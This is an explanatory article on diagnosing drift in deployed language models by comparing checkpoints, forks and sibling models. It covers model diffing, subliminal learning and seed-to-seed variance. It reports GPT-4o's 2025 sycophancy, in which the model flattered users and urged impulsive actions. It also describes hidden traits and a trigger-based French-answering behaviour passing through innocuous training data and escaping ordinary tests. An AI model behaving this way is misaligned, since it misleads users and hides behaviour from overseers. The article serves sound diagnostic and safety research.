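# Using sibling checkpoints and forked copies to diagnose a deployed AI model that has drifted

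## Checkpoints, forks and siblings, and what comparing them can show

Developers often change large language models after release by retraining them, rewriting the instructions they run under or moving them to other hardware. Sometimes users then notice that a model behaves differently. The developer usually still has older saved versions of the model, and often has other versions with the same ancestor. Running these versions alongside the changed model is one of the main ways to find out what happened to it.

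OpenAI faced such a case in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April and saw over the weekend that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, engineers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could do this without knowing the cause, which took longer to find.

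### The parts of a model and the members of its family

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As the tokens pass through the model's layers, each layer computes further numbers, the *activations*. Most current models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its result to a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe as a shared channel between the layers. From the final total the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

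$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and at zero the program always picks the highest-scoring one. It then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but the activations depend on the text.

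Training sets a model's weights. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. At OpenAI, the model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training a model further on a smaller or more specific dataset, as when a business adapts a model to legal research.

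A *LoRA adapter* is a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which takes fewer resources than training the whole model. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical adapter might add two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which is convenient for diagnosis.

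A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. A model's *parent* is the checkpoint from which its training started. A *fork* is an exact copy of a checkpoint that somebody then trains or uses separately. Two models are *siblings* if they started from the same parent and were trained separately. A *matched control* is a sibling whose training differs only in the ingredient under suspicion. *Drift* is a change in behaviour relative to a reference copy, so a claim of drift is incomplete unless the copy is specified.

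Release dates are a poor guide to these relationships. OpenAI writes that each ChatGPT update involves new post-training, and that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. Two successive versions of GPT-4o may therefore be siblings rather than parent and child.

### Three sources of changed behaviour

Answers can differ even when the weights are the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name leads to a service assembled at the time of the request. Besides the weights, the service typically includes system prompts, a document retrieval pipeline, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these layers on separate schedules, often without changing the name.

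When diagnosing drift, it is useful to distinguish the weights, the *serving configuration* (whatever the operator sets up around the weights) and the *context* (the text given to the model in one conversation, including earlier turns and any stored memory about the user).

The GPT-4o episode began with new weights. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saw what looked like a similar problem, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Both were changes to the serving configuration. The third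 cause was a bug, introduced on 26 March, in code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. The code kept clearing it at every turn after that, so the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

That bug was in the serving software but caused damage through the context, so the categories overlap. A system prompt is also mechanically just more text for the model to read, but it counts as serving configuration because the operator sets it for everyone.

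Context in the narrower sense can lead two users of the same model to report different behavior on the same day, both accurately. OpenAI noticed that stored user memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Faults in the serving layer can also affect only some requests. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, according to a postmortem that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. According to Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected only a small percentage of requests to one model.

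### Crossing old and new weights with old and new serving set-ups

A developer who has kept last month's weights and configuration can separate the effects of changes to each by running every combination of the old and current versions on the same prompts.

| | Old serving set-up | New serving set-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | Last month's assistant | Effect of the serving change alone |
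| **New weights** | Effect of the weight change alone | This month's assistant |

Suppose that last month's assistant flattered the user in 4% of test conversations and this month's does so in 16%. If the new weights in the old set-up give 15%, and the old weights in the new set-up give 5%, the weights account for nearly all of the rise. If both mixed cells stay at 4%, neither change is enough alone and the behaviour needs the two together. Write $B(w,s)$ for the rate with weights $w$ and set-up $s$. The size of this joint effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is

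$$[B(\text{new},\text{new}) - B(\text{old},\text{new})] - [B(\text{new},\text{old}) - B(\text{old},\text{old})]$$

That comes to zero in the first example and 12 percentage points in the second. Interactions occur in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answers had shifted clearly with reasoning switched off but hardly at all with it on.

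Anthropic ran a small crossing of this kind during the Claude Code investigation. It had shipped the word-limit line on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched from Opus 4.6 that day got both new weights and a new prompt. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and reran a broader set of evaluations on both models. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, which indicates that the prompt caused it.

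OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger example. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT, although users who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask it different questions. To test whether the prompt alone explained the increase, OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training with and without it. The two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. Training had evidently changed the weights in a way that increased mentions even without the prompt, and the prompt increased them further. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had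 it, then mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

Crossing has practical problems. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release, so new weights may do badly in an old set-up simply because nobody has tuned that pairing. The context also has to be the same in every cell, which in practice means replaying stored conversations. The choice of conversations matters a good deal, because a test made of fresh, single questions would have missed the idle-session bug. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first. Replaying a fixed history also hides any drift that builds up over a conversation as the model reads its own earlier answers.

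Outsiders mostly cannot run the crossed comparison. Ristea and Mavroudis spent two months checking the configuration identifier that OpenAI attaches to its responses, across six model names. They concluded that even the dated, supposedly frozen versions were too unstable to serve as a fixed reference.

### Four comparisons and the question each one answers

Once the serving set-up and the context are under control, the developer still has to choose which relative to put beside the changed model.

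| Compared with | What differs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Nothing but chance | Is this noise? |
| An earlier checkpoint | All the training in between | What changed since then? |
| A matched control | One ingredient of the training | Did that ingredient cause it? |
| A repeat run with another random seed | Chance events during training | Would it happen again? |

Comparing a model with itself is useful because identical weights do not always give identical answers. Most services draw tokens at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that even at temperature zero, commercial services do not reliably return the same answer to the same prompt. The main reason, according to a passage that Willison quotes, is that the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests it processes in one batch. Different batch sizes can round the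 arithmetic slightly differently, and when two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen.

Kaplan's *null test* takes two independent samples from one unchanged model and checks that the measured difference between them is zero within error. To show why the test is needed, he gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With a thousand answers in each sample, that is a rise from four bad answers to nine, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

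An earlier checkpoint is the natural reference after an incident, and it may be all that anyone needs to decide whether to roll back. It is weak evidence about causes, because the comparison shows only the combined effect of everything that changed between the two versions. OpenAI's April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, among others, and comparing the model before and after the update cannot show how much each one contributed to the problem.

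A matched control can isolate the effect of harmful training data. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful and compared them with siblings he had fine-tuned only on correct medical advice. Both groups were fine-tuned on medicine, so the effect of that shared training cancels out in the comparison. The untouched parent would have been the wrong reference for this purpose, because fine-tuning on harmless material can also shift a model's behaviour.

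The choice of control still needs care when changes to the training recipe interact. OpenAI tests many changes independently before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Adding one change at a time to the old recipe would miss such a fault. Removing one at a time from the full new recipe is more likely to find it, but requires another training run for each change.

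Training also involves chance. A *random seed* is the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data, and a run with another seed can produce a somewhat different model. Barez and colleagues describe the general design as a forked-run experiment, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor, which may be the seed itself, and the resulting models are compared. Repeating this over many seeds separates what the recipe reliably produces from the accidents of a single run. It also shows how large a difference between a model and its matched control could be due to chance. If the two differ by five percentage points, and reruns of the same recipe differ among themselves by as much, the difference is not good evidence that the suspected ingredient had an effect. These reruns are expensive for a large commercial model, so a developer may have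 only one run of each kind to compare.

### Detecting, predicting and explaining

Someone who compares related models may want to *detect* that behaviour has drifted, *predict* what the changed model will do on untested inputs, or *explain* what caused the change. It is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

OpenAI detected the problem in November 2025, when a count showed that ChatGPT was writing the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as it had before GPT-5.1 came out. It found the explanation months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, by comparing training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

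The explanation is persuasive, but it rests on correlations. The direct test would be to compare the model with a sibling trained the same way except without that reward signal. The remedy OpenAI describes is not such a test, because it both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

If an update leaves 95% of a model's answers unchanged, the old checkpoint predicts the new model's answers with 95% accuracy but is wrong on all the answers that changed, which are the ones that matter. A fair evaluation has to include a separate score for the inputs on which the two versions disagree.

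A pattern of activations that appears in the fine-tuned model but not in its parent may work well as an alarm for drift. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that it does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the pattern to produce its behaviour. Because the methods for finding such patterns also sometimes report differences that do not exist, they recommend treating the findings as hypotheses. Kaplan thinks that asking the drifted model about itself does not avoid the problem, because the same altered weights produce its answer.

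### Where the term "model diffing" comes from

After a program changes, programmers usually read the *diff*, a list of the lines that differ from the previous version, instead of rereading the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposes reviewing the safety of AI models in the same way, by focusing on what has changed since a previously deployed version. The paper traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led and which studied the internals of neural networks. Olah presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

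*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Evan Hubinger presents as his own interpretation of Olah's thinking, gives an early public description of model diffing. It describes model diffing as systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts. One proposed use is to track how a model changes over training, in a form that an overseer can inspect. The formal definition by Barez and colleagues keeps this emphasis on internals, but they also discuss methods that compare only the outputs of two models, and the term now covers both kinds of comparison.

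The analogy with software is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, reading only the diff relies on somebody having properly reviewed the old version, because the diff doesn't show faults that both versions share. Second, a programmer can understand each changed line in a software diff. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's is simple and just as exact, but it produces billions of small numbers with no labels.

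## Theory: why copies with a common origin stay comparable

A list of billions of weight differences is hard to interpret, but when the differences are small, calculus gives a simple rule for how they affect behaviour. The rule also explains why models with the same parent respond to training in related ways, and when they should stop doing so.

### The first-order approximation

Write $\theta_0$ for the parent's weights and $\Delta$ for the weight difference, so that the fine-tuned model has weights $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the logits that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on some fixed set of prompts. For small $\Delta$,

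$$f(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx f(\theta_0)+J\Delta$$

Here $J$ is a table of derivatives with one row per logit and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes as that weight increases, measured at the parent's weights. Multiplying $J$ by $\Delta$ adds up, for each logit, the separate effects of all the weight changes.

The table $J$ depends only on the parent and the prompts, so it is the same for every model fine-tuned from that parent. If two siblings have weight differences $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, their logits differ by about $J(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)$, because whatever they inherited from the parent cancels. Effects also add, so a model with both changes should have logits near $f(\theta_0)+J\Delta_A+J\Delta_B$. The changes can still interact in how they affect rates of behaviour, because probabilities are not a linear function of logits. When several training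 changes seem harmless individually but cause problems when combined, as OpenAI suspected of its April 2025 update, the reason may be this nonlinearity or a failure of the approximation itself.

A model with a single weight shows how the approximation fails. If the output is $w^2$ and the parent has $w=1$, the derivative at the parent is 2. Raising $w$ by 0.1 gives a predicted output of 1.2 and a true output of 1.21. Raising it by 1 gives a prediction of 3 and a true value of 4, so a change ten times larger produces an error a hundred times larger. Large updates should therefore break the approximation. Long training should too, because each training step follows the derivatives at the current weights, which gradually move away from $J$.

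A developer who holds both checkpoints can check this directly by adding 1% of $\Delta$ to the parent, measuring the shift in the logits with high-precision arithmetic, multiplying it by 100, and comparing the result with the shift that the full $\Delta$ produces. How closely the two match may differ from one prompt to another, since each prompt has its own derivatives.

### Subliminal learning and its theorem

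In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on the numbers, and the student began to prefer owls. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues call the reason for this one of the central puzzles of the subject.

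Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem. Its core is short if the student learns by squared error. The teacher has weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, the student starts at $\theta_0$, and the student's loss is

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by an amount that depends on a learning rate $\eta$. At $\theta_0$ the gradient is $J^\top\big(f(\theta_0)-f(\theta_0+\Delta)\big)$, where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. The first-order approximation turns the bracket into $-J\Delta$, so the student's first step is

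$$s=\eta J^\top J\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with $\Delta$, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

$$\Delta\cdot s=\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative. The derivatives in $J$ concern only the number prompts, so the argument holds even if numbers have no connection to owls. The step is zero only if, to first order, the teacher's change did not alter its answers to the number prompts.

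Moving towards the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's preference. To connect the two, the theorem assumes that the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step, of size $\varepsilon$, on some loss $L_T$ that falls as the model favours owls. Then $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T$, and the student's step changes $L_T$ by about $-\tfrac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, which is never positive. A real teacher takes many steps, and its total change need not point along that gradient. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the proof as a local result about the student's first update, which gives no assurance about a whole training run once the teacher has moved far from the shared start.

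### A two-weight example

For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. Its output on a number prompt is $a+2b$, so $J=(1\;\;2)$, and its owl score is $3a+b$. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the owl score changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta=(0.3,\,0.1)$. This raises its owl score by 1.0 and its number output by 0.5.

A student that starts at zero trains on the number output alone, with $\eta=0.1$. It moves by $0.1\times0.5\times(1,2)=(0.05,\,0.10)$. The inner product of this change with $\Delta$ is 0.025, equal to $\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$ as the theorem requires. The student's owl score rises by 0.25, a quarter of the teacher's gain, although its training included no owl questions.

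A student from another parent, whose number output is $a-4b$, moves by $(0.05,\,-0.20)$ when trained on the same data. The inner product is $-0.005$, and if the owl score is still $3a+b$, it falls by 0.05. If both parents began with the same outputs, the inner product is $\eta\,(J_S\Delta)\cdot(J_T\Delta)$, where $J_T$ and $J_S$ are the teacher's and student's derivatives. It can have either sign because it is no longer a sum of squares.

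It can also be large and positive. A student with number output $2a+b$ would move by $(0.10,\,0.05)$ and gain 0.35, more than the teacher's own sibling did. So the theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, and transfer between unrelated models would not contradict it. For real models pretrained separately, even the inner product means little, because a given weight in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

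### Tests in small networks

The cleanest experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and the student trains only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. In the version reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a student that started from the teacher's initial weights classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student with different initial weights classified 9.52% correctly, about the level of guessing. Accuracy also stayed at chance when the researchers froze the layers that feed both kinds of output, so the transfer happens in those shared layers.

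These students took many steps, so the one-step result does not cover their training by itself. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained 100 students and compared each update with the gradient for digit classification. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but the agreement was weak. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For rough comparison, two random directions in the space of that network's about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine near 0.002, positive or negative.

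They then removed the part of each update that helped with digits. Accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the students matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good causal evidence that a very slight agreement, sustained over training, produces the effect in this network. To explain why the agreement persists, Li and colleagues split the student's update into three parts. The first never works against the teacher's learning. The other two, which come from changing derivatives and from the teacher's other training examples, can work for or against it. They expect these two to average out, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

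### Does the origin matter in language models?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models that include versions with different initial weights or training data. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, trained students on number sequences the teacher generated, and trained controls on numbers from the unmodified base model. They measured the probability of the animal's name after prompts such as "The animal I admire most is the". The table gives the share of students that scored higher than every control for their pair of models, and the median gain, in percentage points, among those students only.

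| Teacher and student share | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97%, gain 35.3 | 86%, gain 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47%, gain 6.0 | 37%, gain 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16%, gain 1.9 | 48%, gain 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, gain 0.8 | 37%, gain 2.5 |

"Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the choice of corpus for OLMo. Even the result in the bottom row is well above chance. In Pythia, 5,010 of the 26,879 students in that row beat every control, whereas shuffling the labels produced 586 or fewer in 95% of trials. Transfer does not require a common origin, since it also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes (18% of students) and between Pythia and OLMo (14%).

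In the theorem, "shared initialization" means that the teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same checkpoint, $\theta_0$. Two models that start pretraining with the same random weights but read their data in a different order no longer share $\theta_0$. Only the first row of the table meets the theorem's condition, and that row has by far the largest effects. Sharing initial random weights helped in Pythia but had no detectable benefit in OLMo.

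Repeating the training recipe is not enough to recreate a parent model either. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original initial weights, data order and version of the training code, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. They also found that three released Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had been reset to the original's weights at the first step. For a developer who wants a close relative of a drifted model, a saved checkpoint is therefore much more useful than the instructions for training one, though it is worth checking that the checkpoint is labelled correctly.

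The nearest checkpoint is not always the most responsive. Numbers from teachers built on Pythia's step-85,000 checkpoint shifted later checkpoints more than the step-85,000 checkpoint itself. Across pairs of checkpoints, the strength of transfer was close to the product of how well the teacher's checkpoint transmits and how well the student's checkpoint learns, with a correction for how near the two are.

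### Why another experiment found no transfer

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to spelling. Training a fresh copy of Qwen3.6 on 11,000 of those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the teacher's and student's adapters were both restricted to the attention layers, the student scored 59.8%. A student from a different base model, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

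The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues searched thousands of runs for any transfer and mostly found small gains between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues tested one pair of models on 3,300 questions. With that many questions, sampling error alone makes a difference of about 1.4 percentage points hard to detect, so they could have missed an effect as small as the typical one between unrelated Pythia models.

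The traits also differ in what they require. Every language model already gives "dog" some probability as a favourite animal, and a nudge is enough to raise it. Counting letters requires a computation that Dubiński and colleagues could not elicit with any system prompt they tried, and the best prompt reached only 29.8%. It seems plausible that a preference can cross between models through rough statistics while a skill depends on details of particular weights. Tang and colleagues offer some support for this. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred first, 40–92% of the transfer remained within Pythia models, but only 5–36% within OLMo. They did not show that frequencies also explain transfer between models.

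Transfer also depends on the form of the training data. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model, and the teacher's animal preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the probability of the animal's name, even in text that never mentions it. When students learned from only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, excluding animal names removed almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, while some remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between those two Pythia models therefore probably came directly from the probabilities of animal names.

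Blank and colleagues propose a mechanism that would make transfer strong within a model and weak between different models. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They argue that an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Some of the vector's effects would be meaningful in any model, but number sequences mainly reflect effects specific to the model it came from. In their test, a model's own vectors helped it predict its own biased number sequences, while OLMo-3's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen2.5's sequences.

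Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and the preference shift grew 1.9-fold in a Gemma model and 1.3-fold in a Llama model. Random noise has no meaning outside the pair that shares it, so arbitrary features shared by the two sets of weights evidently help to carry the signal. However, a single steering vector cannot fully explain the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues' best vector for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy and failed completely on counts above ten, where the student with the attention-only adapter still got 11.1% right.

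A failed transfer is also only weak evidence that the data contain no signal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered prompts naming the teacher's favourite animal from number data that had not affected the student. They then produced the effect by changing how the student was trained. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect can disappear when the system prompt differs between fine-tuning and testing.

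Researchers have not settled whether teacher and student must share a base model. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) still state in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that they must. The evidence from Tang and colleagues is strong enough to reject this as a general rule. It is still reasonable to expect it to hold for number sequences and a single training recipe, where transfer between unrelated models tends to be small.

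A matched control trained on text that the suspect model wrote may therefore pick up the trait under investigation, even if the developer removes every visible mention of the trait from that text.

### Averaging two copies

Closeness has a second meaning, which concerns the space between two models. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers part of the way, forked them, and finished training each fork with its data in a different random order. They then tested the models on the straight line between the two results, whose weights are

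$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The *error barrier* is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. Forks made at the very start of training usually had a high barrier between them, except in the smallest network. Forks made later, but still early in training, had almost no barrier, so averaging their weights gave a model about as accurate as either. Frankle and colleagues call such a pair *linearly connected*.

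Two networks can behave identically even though averaging their weights produces a network that behaves differently. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results. With first weights $(1,-1)$ and second weights $(1,-1)$, it returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units changes the weights to $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ but leaves the behaviour the same. The average of the two networks has every weight equal to zero, so it always outputs zero. Forks of a trained checkpoint start with their units in the same order, which is one reason subtracting or averaging their weights can make sense.

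The two senses of closeness are related. If the first-order approximation holds for both copies, averaging their weights averages their outputs, and for a loss such as squared error, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the mean of the two copies' losses. A low-error path between the copies does not imply that the approximation holds, because the derivatives can change greatly along the path.

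Siblings fine-tuned from one pretrained model shared nearly all of their training before they separated, so a low barrier between them would be unsurprising. But Frankle's forks saw the same data in a different order, while fine-tuned siblings may see quite different data. The developer can test the model halfway between two siblings instead of assuming that it works.

### Small weight changes and rare behaviours

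Researchers usually judge both kinds of closeness by averaging over ordinary inputs. In the two-weight model, the change $\Delta=(0.02,\,-0.01)$ leaves the number output $a+2b$ unchanged. But if an unusual prompt had output $100a-300b$, the same change would raise that output by 5. The size of a weight difference therefore sets no useful limit on how much the output may change on an untested prompt.

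Error barriers can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one input in 100,000 can raise the average error by at most 0.001 percentage points, so two copies could be linearly connected even if only one of them has the fault. Random testing is not much better, even for a more common fault. If a phrase that triggers bad behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

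Dubiński and colleagues built a case of this kind. They fine-tuned teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students from the same base on the teachers' next-token probabilities for number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teachers' training, and on none of the prompts with male names or no names. Comparing the students with their parent on prompts without names would not have revealed the change.

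## Training experiments: how far copies of one checkpoint diverge

The first-order theory suggests that copies of one checkpoint should stay close if they are trained only briefly, but it doesn't predict how far apart copies of a real model will end up. Researchers have measured this spread by training the same model many times with different random seeds.

### One checkpoint, many seeds

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, studied BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. To use BERT as a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer with random weights and then fine-tunes the whole network. The researchers did this 2,100 times across four tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They changed only the order of the training examples and the new layer's random starting weights. The models were almost exact forks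 because that layer held only 0.0006% of the weights.

On the largest task, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.003, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the three smaller tasks, with 2,500 to 8,600 examples each, it was between 0.06 and 0.10. Some runs on the smaller tasks did little better than always giving the most common answer.

On the grammar task, fixing either the starting values or the data order reduced the spread between runs only slightly. The standard deviation was 0.101 across all runs, 0.090 among runs with the same starting values and 0.095 among runs with the same data order. Most of the variation therefore came from the particular combination of the two, or from other randomness in training. Repeating only the data order of an earlier run would do little to reproduce its result.

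Runs with similar scores can also give different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Besides accuracy, they measured how often two runs gave the same answer to a test item. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, all five runs were about 92% accurate, yet two runs disagreed on 4% of the items on average. The task has only two possible answers, so when two runs disagree, one of them is right. This means that about a quarter of one run's errors were on items the other run got right.

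The runs disagreed much more on COPA, a task where the model must pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. They averaged 73.2% accuracy, and pairs of runs agreed on 67.6% of the items. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 61%, so starting from the same checkpoint did little to make the runs fail on the same questions.

The size of these effects may be different in current assistants, because BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models and fine-tuning a current assistant does not normally require a new output layer.

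### Equal test scores before training, different results after it

The runs in those two studies shared a pretrained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) instead pretrained 278 small transformers from scratch, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. These models share a training recipe but no checkpoint, so they are less closely related than sibling checkpoints.

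The models learned about an artificial world built from 5,175 cities. A typical line of training text, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", gives the distance between two cities. The text contained seven kinds of geometric statement but never gave a city's coordinates, so a model had to learn something like a map to do well.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from both regions, so a model needed a single map that covered both.

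Random guessing scores 0.06 on this test, and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.10. Models that had never seen a statement connecting the two regions reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as evidence of a joint map.

All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their scores on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 scored above 0.205, and 15 reached 0.30. Most of the others had learned the fine-tuning task well within each region, where the median accuracy was 0.89. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would succeed, as only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15.

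Small differences in loss might still have mattered, so Yang and Park removed them. For 266 of the runs, they took the checkpoint at which the loss on held-out text first reached 0.960, give or take 0.005, and fine-tuned from there for half as long. The scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453.

Across runs, scores from this earlier checkpoint had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from the final checkpoint, so the early score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the final one. The slowest runs reached the matching loss only near the end of pretraining, so their two checkpoints are nearly identical, which must raise the correlation somewhat. Even so, a model's own earlier checkpoint predicted its response to training far better than another model with the same loss did.

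Repeating the fine-tuning gave much less variation than repeating the pretraining. Yang and Park chose seven pretrained models from across the range and fine-tuned each one 14 times with different data orders. The best model scored between 0.336 and 0.446, and one of the worst between 0.049 and 0.098. Models near the threshold were less predictable, and one scored between 0.093 and 0.308. In a second test, with 43 randomly chosen models and 10 repeats each, the choice of pretrained model explained 74% of the variation.

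The models' activations caused the difference in scores. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's activations at the fifth of their six layers, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' scores on the mixed test rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. When Yang and Park instead trained the same two models to imitate the good model's outputs, both scored 0.07, although they then agreed with it on 83–84% of next tokens. A developer who compares only the outputs of two checkpoints could therefore miss a difference that will matter at the next update.

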